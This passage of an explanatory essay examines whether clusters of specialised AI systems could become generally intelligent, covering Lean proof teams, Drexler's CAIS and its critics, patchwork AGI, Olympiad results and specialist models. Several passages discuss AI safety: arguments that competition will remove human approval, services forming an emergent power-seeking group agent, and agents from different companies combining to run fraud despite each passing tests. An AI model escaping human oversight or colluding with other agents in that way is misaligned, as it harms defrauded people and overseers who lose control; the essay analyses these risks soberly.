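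According to Kim and colleagues, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This rule matched 15 of 16 cases on the two sets of tasks they used to check it. But on the office tasks, a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical term for this effect was also not significant after they corrected for testing many terms at once. The 45% figure is therefore better treated as a rough guide than as a threshold.

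The study's main limitation for the cluster forecast is that every agent was a general-purpose model. In most teams, all the agents were the same model with different instructions, so they had the same gaps in ability. The study therefore measures the overhead of coordination but does not show how much narrow components would add. Kim and colleagues suggest studying teams of specialised models in future work. A specialist that can do something no other member can do might add enough to outweigh the overhead, even where a team of copies could not.

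### Teams that write computer-checked proofs

In late 2026, much larger teams of agents did work that no single agent had done, and a narrow program called Lean was essential to their success. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Its kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted.

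The company Axiom Math worked on formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

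The agents started from a plan the staff gave them. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so the project combined people, language models and a proof checker.

The language models did the work that needed breadth. They read articles by many authors, translated them into Lean, supplied missing steps and rewrote whatever the kernel rejected. They also found that a 1986 proof of one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, relied on a claim that is false for a particular group. The kernel could reject the faulty step but could not suggest a repair. Huxiu reports that the AI system worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem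 that closed the gap.

The kernel made the work reliable at a scale that the models could not have reached alone. The finished work contains about 2.05 million declarations (separate definitions and results). If a model made an undetected mistake in just one declaration in a million, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all 2.05 million were correct would be only about 13%. Because the kernel checks every step, a wrong step cannot spread to later results.

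Lean's kernel provides nearly ideal error detection for a long chain of steps, because mathematics has an exact standard for a valid step. But the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the final statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend.

A related project led by Tsinghua University shows how such a team can avoid duplicated work and conflicting changes. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes the project's system, FormaTheoria. By August 2026, it had completed four major theorems on the way to the same classification. FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel, proves a result that several tasks need only once, and makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This arrangement was 4.2 times faster than working without parallel tasks. When FormaTheoria finds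 something doubtful in the source, it stops and passes the question to a person.

Dozens of agents could work together here even though Kim and colleagues found that working together often hurt small teams' performance. One reason is that a mathematical statement in Lean is an exact interface. Once the team has fixed the statement of a result, one agent can use it while another is still proving it, so agents can work in parallel even on a long chain of reasoning. Lean's kernel also checks each proof, so the agents don't need to debate whether it is right. In addition, these projects were not limited to a single agent's budget.

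The method also worked in another branch of mathematics. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published nine days after the classification, translates a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into some 16 million lines of Lean. The same checker works for both subjects, whereas Hearsay-II needed new knowledge sources for each new task. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to join fields together, but all of mathematics can share one formal language, and medicine and logistics have nothing comparable.

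### Which part had to come first

These systems are good evidence for the premise that combination adds ability. The specialists in HuggingGPT let a text-only model handle images and speech, and Lean gave teams of agents a degree of certainty they could not have reached on their own. The systems also make the premise about integration more plausible, since a coordinator that reads descriptions of components needs less custom code for each new one.

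Language models that coordinate specialised systems are evidence against the idea that combined specialist systems would come before general AI. Narrow coordinators were enough for spoken translation and quiz questions, where developers knew the task in advance. Systems that accept requests their developers had not anticipated became practical only after general-purpose models could do the planning. In HuggingGPT, the clearest case, the same specialists fulfilled 7% of requests under one coordinator and 63% under another.

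Even the worst of the three coordinators in that comparison was a general-purpose model. None of these studies tested a purely narrow coordinator on the same requests, so they do not prove that one would fail. Kim and colleagues also found that, on web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. This suggests that coordination may need less skill than the work itself, but it does not show that coordination needs less breadth, because the weak coordinators were also general-purpose models.

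A narrow coordinator might still come later. Developers could record how a general model assigns work and train a small model to imitate it, as Belcak and colleagues propose for other repetitive calls. The resulting system could be a cluster in the full sense and cost less than the one it replaced. But developers would still need a general-purpose model to train the coordinator, and the system would probably do badly on requests unlike those in the records.

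The proof-writing teams are further from being clusters than HuggingGPT, because Lean is their main narrow component. The models could still write mathematics without Lean, though people would have to find their mistakes, while Lean without the models could check only what people wrote. Axiom's agents may be narrower than an everyday chat model because they belong to a system dedicated to mathematics, but turning articles by about 100 authors into exact code still takes far more breadth than checking each step.

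## Whether a collection of limited systems could be generally intelligent

HuggingGPT and the proof-writing teams get most of their breadth from general-purpose models. Some theorists think a collection could have breadth as a whole even if every member is limited. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, presented a well-known early version of this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the human mind as a great many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to be a mind. A child's ability to stack blocks, for example, comes partly from an agent called Builder. From the outside, Builder appears to know how to make towers, but it only switches on other agents that find, lift and place the blocks.

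Minsky was explaining minds that already exist, and the parts of a brain develop together. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which introduced Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), gives the most detailed argument that separately built AI systems could be generally intelligent as a group.

### Drexler's argument

Many writers on advanced AI had pictured a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler argued that the same abilities could come from a growing pool of services:

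1. People value AI for the tasks it does, and bounded services can do those tasks. A bounded service does a defined job with limited resources and then stops.
2. Developing a new service is also a set of tasks, so AI services can do that too.
3. A set of services that can supply any task, if necessary by developing a new service, is generally intelligent as a whole.
4. Such a set does not need a single agent with its own long-range goals.

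A system can be bounded without being narrow, because its task can be limited while its knowledge is broad. Drexler's favourite example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. To do this well, a translator might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, and Drexler allows it superhuman knowledge of all three. A set of language models with one job each would therefore fit CAIS but would not be a cluster of narrow systems.

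Drexler also separates competence from learning. An expert who could no longer form new memories might still solve hard problems, and people would still call the expert intelligent. Similarly, a company can sell a fixed driving program while a separate development system learns from driving data from thousands of cars and produces the next version. CAIS can therefore meet the requirement that a general system learns, even if most of its services never learn while in use.

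### Dividing work into services

Drexler's main evidence that services can cover difficult work is that organisations already divide it among specialists. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers, accountants and sales staff, who can train separately because their subjects overlap little. Medical research also divides into experiments, models of biological systems, reviews of proposals, budgets and clinical practice. Drexler sees no reason to tell one powerful agent to cure cancer when separate services could do these jobs under the human oversight the law already requires.

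Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, replied in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that many complex tasks are not so easy to divide. While writing the commentary, for example, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and often revised it. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay, since the two would have to share that changing impression throughout.

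Ngo accepts that a general AI might have modules. He objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, each module's role and connections, because systems that learn their own internal divisions tend to perform better. The move towards end-to-end training in self-driving cars supports his view.

Drexler's partial answer is that developers can train a service end to end as long as its job is bounded. Essay-writing could then be one service, with no need to pass impressions between several. But a service that can understand and discuss any idea is already very broad. Ngo describes the resulting dilemma in terms of safety, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. Clusters face much the same choice, because larger components are easier to combine but less narrow.

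The disagreement is mostly about the later stages. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

### The cost of each service

Another reason to expect separate services comes from economics. A factory whose workers each learn one role usually produces more than a factory of generalists, and very large, all-purpose operations can become expensive to manage. The researcher Matthew Barnett used this argument to support Drexler's view, but revised his position in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023).

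Barnett had come to think that the CAIS picture left out foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for each task. Alternatively, a company could spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task. The totals are:

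| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others slowly. If they instead adapted a general model, they could automate almost nothing until somebody had paid for that model, and then a great deal very quickly. Barnett noted that real models become more general by degrees, so the change would be less abrupt than in his example. He also expected only a few companies to be able to afford the best foundation models. Most services would then be built on a handful of models and might share the same flaws.

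Specialist systems would still be useful because they are cheaper to run. A translation service can manage with a small, compressed model, whereas an AI chief executive would probably benefit from as much breadth as possible. Barnett still agreed with much of CAIS, including its prediction of millions of AI systems instead of one. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler applied CAIS to language models and continued to treat general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

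Barnett's revision weakens the cluster forecast more than it weakens CAIS. Drexler needs services to be bounded, and a service adapted from a general model can still be bounded. But the cluster forecast needs specialists to come before general AI, and Barnett's cheap specialists, like those Belcak and colleagues proposed, come after the general model.

### Making a service on demand

CAIS also depends on the second step of Drexler's argument, that services can develop new services. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering the tasks it can do. Software represents tasks and services as long lists of numbers, so that a task lies near the services that suit it. When a request arrives, the system looks for the nearest tile.

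Searching such a space is fast. Drexler cites a method that could find 100 close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds, which the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, the system has two further options:

- A metalearning system, which has learned how to learn tasks of a certain kind, trains a new service, perhaps starting from a neighbouring one.
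- If that fails, AI research services look for a suitable design, training method and set of data.

Both options cover more ground than an ordinary service but take longer and cost more. They also raise the question of what develops the development services. Drexler answers that these services can build and improve one another, so an endless chain of them isn't needed. Programmers do something similar when they use an existing compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, to build a better one.

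The scheme works best when a new task resembles old ones. A service for spotting rust on bridges could be a useful starting point for one that spots rust on ships. But an unfamiliar task may not closely resemble any old task, or may be matched with the wrong one because the two are only superficially similar. Training a service also requires data and a way to tell good results from bad, which IBM lacked when it took Watson into cancer care.

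Ngo objects that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to unify them in one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. He concludes that metalearning is very important but does not fit naturally into CAIS. Drexler includes it as a backstop for unusual requests, so they disagree about how much of the work it would do. A backstop that handled a large share of requests by itself would be hard to describe as one limited service among many.

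### What "comprehensive" assumes

A complete set of services is generally intelligent almost by definition. Drexler writes that the C in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI could do something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible. This is fair, but his critics then have to dispute whether CAIS is feasible, which the definition does not settle.

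Ngo doubts that limited modules would be enough, even if each worked well. He thinks combining them for new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world, so he expects CAIS to need an "overseer" that can make and monitor long, complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. Drexler does say that high-level services, including those that develop other services, would delegate to narrower ones.

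### An outbreak that no service covers

Suppose a country has excellent separate services for diagnosing patients, sequencing genes, managing food supplies, planning transport and negotiating contracts. A new disease appears among farm workers on both sides of a border, and nobody knows yet that an insect living in stored grain carries it. To stop it, somebody must identify the insect, replace the infested grain before people go hungry, and persuade two hostile governments to close a shared market, but no service exists for this combination of tasks.

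The diagnostic service labels the cases as severe influenza, the closest match among the illnesses it can identify. The food service records more spoiled grain than usual. Both services are working correctly. A narrow alarm could report that both numbers are high, but it would probably report many unrelated oddities on the same day. Picking out this pair requires some reason to think that the grain might be related to the fever.

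**Defining the job.** None of the services can accept a request like "Stop the outbreak," so some part of the system has to turn it into smaller jobs and decide what success means, including how much hunger is acceptable in exchange for fewer infections. The jobs also depend on one another. The biologists need samples that only the governments can release, and the governments will not discuss closing the market until the biologists can say how long it must stay shut.

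Drexler's method could do well at building what is missing. Existing pest-control services might provide data and a starting point for a program that recognises the new insect. A service that manages the whole response is much harder to train, because there are no past cases of this outbreak and no agreed way to score a response.

After a week, traders avoid the closed market by taking grain over mountain paths, which spreads the insect to new villages. Some part of the system has to detect that a successful negotiation has made the epidemic worse, then change the plan and divide the work again.

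In Drexler's model, people could do much of this. Services would suggest options, ask for clarification and criticise plans, and officials would choose what to do. That might be an excellent way to handle an epidemic, but some of the general intelligence would come from people.

Without people, the part of the system that connects the fever to the grain must know enough about biology, trade and politics to see how each affects the others. It could know far less biology than the gene-sequencing service and still not be narrow. Drexler could divide its work among one service that suggests causes, another that checks them against data and a third that looks for flaws. Each would have a bounded job, but the first would have to suggest causes for unexplained events in any field, so its subject matter would be almost unlimited. The outbreak is therefore less of a problem for CAIS, which allows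 services that broad, than for a super-cluster of purely narrow ones.

The example leaves open the possibility that narrow parts could together cope with something new. The human immune system deals with germs that no ancestor met, though none of its cells understands disease. It produces an enormous variety of antibodies, largely at random, and multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind to the germ. This works because each trial takes few resources and feedback is quick. The same method would not work for negotiations between two governments, because they would not consider a million random proposals.

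The brain also suggests that limited parts can form a general intelligence, since none of its parts is a general mind. But Ngo points out that CAIS requires each service to perform a specific, known task, because otherwise every lobe of the brain would count as a service and the model would exclude nothing. A lobe is also useless as a separate product, so the brain offers little support for the idea that general intelligence could be assembled from finished programs.

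### Why a firm is a different case

Drexler reasonably treats firms as evidence that specialists can have superhuman abilities as a group, since a firm can build an airliner and none of its employees could do so alone. But firms consist of people with general intelligence who do narrow jobs. A warehouse clerk who finds strange insects in the grain and has heard that farm workers are sick can telephone a doctor, even though disease isn't part of the clerk's job.

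Employers rely on employees to fill the gaps between jobs more than job descriptions suggest. In a form of industrial action called a work-to-rule, employees do only what their contracts and procedures require, which can cause serious delays. A cluster of narrow programs would always operate this way, because each program would do only its specified task. Firms are good evidence that dividing work extends what general minds can do, but they are much weaker evidence that systems without general minds could fill the gaps between jobs.

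### Whether the system needs an agent

Drexler also claims that a collection of services need not behave like one agent with its own long-range goals. Several rational agents do not automatically form a single agent, because they can compete, disagree and criticise each other's proposals. A client who distrusts one service can ask a rival. Some services, such as a fixed translation program, cannot bargain or adapt their behaviour to another system's purposes.

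In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition will favour agents over "tool AIs", systems that only provide information and leave people to act on it. His economic argument is that people slow things down. If human approval takes half the time of a process, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, human judgement was once valuable, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

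Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to use outside software. It can also behave like a tool by declining to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

These arguments work well against a plan in which people must approve every action, but CAIS services can include agents that drive cars or run experiments. Drexler needs the agents' goals to stay bounded, and an agent can choose its own data and actions while pursuing a bounded goal.

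Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to give up control of some decisions, such as financial trades and missile defence, but he expects them to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed. For example, if software makes a trade in a millisecond and a person takes a second to approve it, approval makes the process about 1,000 times slower. If ministers take two days to choose a plan that runs for a year, the delay is about half of one per cent of the plan's length.

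Saving time is only one reason to remove people. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. It might then merge its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, and give that system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler also expects somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. He claims that people could get the benefits of general AI without such agents, not that nobody will build them.

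An agent could also emerge from the services themselves. In a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that specialised systems can act together as one general agent. One component might make plans, another forecast their effects and a third spend the money. If the group pursues a common goal across many kinds of task, it can have the abilities and dangers of an agent even though no component is one. Drexler concedes that services might interact in this way and calls for research on how to avoid it. Rival services that serve different clients are less likely to act as one agent than services that all follow instructions from a single planner.

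### Patchwork AGI

The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is a more recent idea related to CAIS. It involves a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have different skills, tools and access to information. Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group can produce. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a coordinating agent delegates the work and assembles the result. As more agents join and learn to find one another, the range of tasks the group can do could grow to cover most of what people do, even if nobody designed a general system.

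The reasons for combining specialised systems are largely economic. The most capable model is too expensive for many everyday tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents, and for other agents that can choose among them and combine their work. Useful knowledge is also scattered. An average agent with access to a hospital's records can answer questions that a much more capable model without access cannot.

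Most of these agents are language models with tools, and they are usually not narrow. Unlike AlphaFold, they can attempt a new kind of job from written instructions. In the outbreak, an agent that managed grain supplies might read about the sick farm workers and ask a medical agent whether insects could be responsible. Because its components are already broad and lack only some of the skills, reliability or access that a general system needs, patchwork AGI is more plausible than a general system made of purely narrow parts. For the same reason, it gives the cluster forecast less support than its name suggests.

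Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned about safety. Developers usually test and train models one at a time, so they could miss abilities that appear only when agents from several companies work together. For instance, one agent might collect people's addresses, another write persuasive letters and a third send them in bulk. Each could pass its own safety tests, but together they could run a large fraud, and no company would have tested the combination because none released it. Tomašev and colleagues propose, among other measures, controlled markets for agents, with records of their transactions and reputations.

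### Collectives that start with general members

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers a later stage: how AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. One possible route to ASI is for many AGIs to join together.

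The four ideas start with different members and predict different results:

| Idea | Members | What the group becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI super-cluster | narrow systems | a broad system and, on the forecast, eventually AGI |
| CAIS | bounded services, some with broad knowledge | general intelligence, up to a superhuman level |
| Patchwork AGI | agents that fall short of AGI | AGI |
| AGI collective | AGIs | ASI |

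Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to organise such a collective. In a market, prices and auctions would steer agents towards useful work. In a centralised group, one AGI would direct the others. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive cannot talk to every employee, but an AGI might be able to talk to every agent it directs.

Genewein and colleagues also take the possibility of a group agent more seriously than Drexler does. A fully automated corporation, for example, might have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. Drexler sees specialisation as a way to avoid building one powerful agent, but they suggest it could have the opposite effect, because specialists have to coordinate and a group agent may easily emerge when they do.

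They find little deep specialisation so far. In today's collectives, the "specialists" are often copies of a generalist model with different instructions, and much of the gain in efficiency comes from working in parallel. They say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more together than the sum of its members. This is a real weakness for the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which depends on agents having complementary abilities.

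## Whether general-purpose models arrive first

The fourth premise of the cluster forecast is that combined specialist systems will reach general capability before any single system does. A general-purpose model could undermine this forecast without being fully general. If one model already handles most of the tasks a super-cluster would cover, few people have a reason to build the super-cluster as a step towards general AI.

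### Why specialists might come first

Individual specialist systems came before general-purpose models. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2020, AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods, when the best language models could not reliably do long multiplication.

One reason is that a narrow task often comes with good data and a clear test. The rules of chess determine who has won. AlphaFold's developers could train it on about 170,000 protein structures and measure its progress in a regular blind contest. There is no equivalent record of everything a capable adult can do.

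Specialists are also cheaper to run, but only heavy use recovers the cost of building one. Suppose a general model costs one cent per task, and a specialist would cost a tenth of a cent per task but $450,000 to build. The specialist saves 0.9 cents per use, so it pays for itself after 50 million uses. A bank that checks a million payments a day would recover the cost in 50 days, while a firm with 10,000 uses a day would need almost 14 years. Specialists therefore make economic sense for common tasks, and general models for the many tasks that come up occasionally.

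The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one general system on a real business or military objective, given equal data, computing power and memory. It argues that the general system would need more training and more safety checks, and would run every request through an enormous network.

Equal resources would suit the narrow networks if their tasks had nothing in common. But if all 1,000 had to read English, each would have to learn it on its own, from a small share of the text. The post also doesn't predict that clusters will come first. Its author thought general AI was probably five to ten years away, and predicted that people would prove it possible and then not bother to use it.

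### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern he saw throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computing power for search or learning.

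In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when search was combined with learning by self-play. Sutton describes a similar pattern in computer vision and speech recognition. He argues that methods that can use more computing keep improving because computing keeps getting cheaper, while the knowledge that researchers can write down by hand runs out.

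One of his examples is the DARPA speech competition that included Hearsay-II and Harpy. He is right that statistical methods took over speech recognition in the following decades, but the competition fits his account less well. Harpy won with a grammar and pronunciations that people had written, and it used a third of the computing that Hearsay-II used.

Sutton's lesson is about general methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. For example, AlphaZero's method was general, but each network it produced played only one board game. The lesson therefore doesn't count against narrow components that learn from data or search widely.

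Sutton's argument is a much better objection to the way engineers join components. When people decide where one component ends and the next begins, they build in their own ideas of how the task divides. The shift to end-to-end training in self-driving cars closely fits the pattern Sutton describes. That pattern also allows clusters to come first in a field, since he says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. But he expects such systems to be overtaken later, which counts against the view that they will keep growing until they become general.

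### The Mathematical Olympiad

The clearest direct comparison between specialised and general-purpose systems comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. Specialised systems reached medal standard in 2024, and general-purpose models did better a year later. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth seven points each, and must write full proofs.

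Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the specialised systems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Its developers used a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry.

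AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

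Both systems needed people to translate the problems first, and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem and learned from those it could prove until it found a full solution. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the later paper on AlphaProof, calls this "problem-specific adaptation".

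The two systems were closer to a toolbox than to a cluster, because each solved its own problems and their scores were added together. Most of the combining happened inside each system, where a language model proposed steps and a formal program checked them or worked out their consequences.

In 2025 Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35.

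OpenAI got the same score with an experimental language model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the model had no tools or internet access and was not specific to the IMO. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the IMO certified Google's result, but OpenAI did not officially enter. Both models solved the first five problems for 35 points, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes was exactly the score needed for gold.

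| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | RedNote, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | experimental language model | dots-note-3.0 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Time | minutes to three days per problem | 4.5-hour limit | two 4.5-hour sessions | a set limit |
| Human help | translation into formal language | hints and a collection of solutions, supplied in advance | no tools or internet | none allowed during the test |
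| Graders | two prominent mathematicians | IMO coordinators | three former medallists | IMO organisers |

Scores from different years are not strictly comparable because the problems change. The seven-point gain is also less striking than the fact that the 2025 models needed no translator and finished in hours instead of days.

The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both winners as general-purpose reasoning models. That is fair, but Google's would be better described as a general model with specialised preparation. Luong and Lockhart say that their team gave it extra training on mathematical problems and proofs, as well as a collection of good solutions and general advice on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

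Two months after the IMO result, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at a world programming final. Lin and Cheng (2025) say in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that this result built directly on the IMO work. This suggests that some skill transferred from mathematics to programming, although the programming version may have had special preparation too. AlphaProof could not have entered the contest because it only proves statements in Lean.

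By July 2026 the maths Olympiad was too easy to separate the best AI systems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a perfect score for dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three related models from the Chinese social media company RedNote. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* adds that Huawei's Celia also scored the full 42 points, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did. An American investor then gave the problems to four more systems, which all got full marks. One of them, from the startup Axiom Math, is dedicated to mathematics, so a more specialised system had caught up as well.

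*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a test of ten research-level problems published in June. The best system got six or seven right. According to Scientific American, its core was a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other language models, including Claude and Gemini, when stuck. Combining models apparently still helped on these harder problems, but every member of the council was general-purpose.

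In Olympiad mathematics, the specialised systems led for about a year. Part of the change must be due to a year of general progress in AI. Nobody published scores for both kinds of system on the same problems in 2024, though Google tested a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language that year and said only that the results "showed great promise".

### A model built for finance

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *BloombergGPT* that general models could not replace specialised ones, citing earlier specialised models in science and medicine. But Bloomberg's staff also needed a wide range of language skills, so the team trained the model on 51% financial text and 49% general text. It beat existing models of similar size by wide margins on financial tasks and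 performed about as well as they did on general ones.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan later tested it on some of the same financial tasks. In one task, models answer a series of questions about a company's accounts, many of which require arithmetic. BloombergGPT had answered about 43% correctly, and GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly without being given any examples. Small models trained for a single job still did better than GPT-4 at some tasks, such as identifying relationships between the people and companies named in a document.

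GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of size. In practice the two go together, because a developer that sells one model to every industry can spend far more on training than a company that serves only one. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival project, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million. At a saving of 0.9 cents per use, Bloomberg would need nearly 300 million uses to recover that cost. The paper also warns that such a model goes out of date quickly because markets change, and BloombergGPT's financial data ended eight months before the model was announced.

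About 82% of the financial text came from web pages, many of which a developer of general models could also collect, even though data was supposed to be Bloomberg's main advantage. Text by Bloomberg's own journalists and analysts made up less than 1% of all the training data. Such private data is valuable, but a company can let a general model look it up instead of training a new model on it.

### One network for 604 tasks

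DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a more literal attempt to put many skills into one system. A single network with about 1.2 billion parameters learned 604 tasks. It used the same parameters to play Atari video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato was broad but mostly worse than specialists. It reached at least half of the expert's score on about 450 of the 604 tasks and fell short of even that low threshold on the rest. A version of the network that DeepMind trained only on Atari games matched or beat the average human player in 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. At that size, learning everything at once seems to have made Gato less skilled at each task.

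DeepMind also tested whether Gato's training helped it learn new tasks from a few examples. The training helped with some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not with an Atari boxing game, perhaps because the game's images looked so different from the rest of the training data. Transfer seems to depend on what the tasks have in common, so training on more tasks doesn't automatically help.

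The experts in these comparisons were mostly other AI systems. DeepMind trained specialist programs on the games and simulated robot tasks, recorded what they did and trained Gato to imitate the recordings. Specialists did come first in this case, but DeepMind combined their skills in one network, whereas a cluster would have kept them as separate components. Larger versions of Gato did better than smaller ones, but developers made much more progress by scaling up models trained mainly on text written by people.

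### Where specialists have survived

Predicting protein structures, forecasting weather and playing chess are the best counterexamples to the idea that general models replace specialists. AlphaFold 3 and newer rivals such as Boltz-2 were built for molecules. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Stockfish has won most of the leading computer chess championships since 2020. New models appear often in the first two fields, but specialised systems were still the main competitors for first place through 2025.

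General-purpose models were far behind specialist engines at chess in 2025. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general-purpose models that August, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a specialist engine, is rated above 3,600 on computer lists. The two scales differ somewhat, and general models have improved since, but a player that far behind has almost no chance of winning a game.

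The form of weather data is an obstacle for language models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast covers the world with about 1.04 million points and tracks 227 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights, which makes about 236 million numbers for a single moment. Written out as text, these would far exceed what a language model can process at once. GraphCast takes them in directly and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

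General models have made more progress with proteins. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on predicting how mutations change what a protein does. The model's ranking of mutations had a correlation of 47.7% with laboratory results, up from 40.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, where 100% would be a perfect match. In a second test, on designing new proteins without tools, Opus 4.8 scored 32.0% and Opus 5 scored 42.5%.

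Anthropic compared Claude only with other Anthropic models, so these results don't show how close it is to the best specialists. Neither test requires Claude to predict a protein's structure, as AlphaFold does. The design test relies on a specialist like AlphaFold, because part of the score is how confidently a folding program predicts that the new protein will hold its shape.

For now, it makes more sense for general models to call specialised tools than to replace them, as when a general model uses Stockfish to choose a chess move. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in business, where generative AI is becoming the "front-end layer" through which companies use specialised systems. The paper also reports that generative AI is taking over work from some of these systems, including those for fraud detection and medical imaging. A customer service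 program, for example, may now use one model to converse, sort requests and find information, tasks that once needed separate models.

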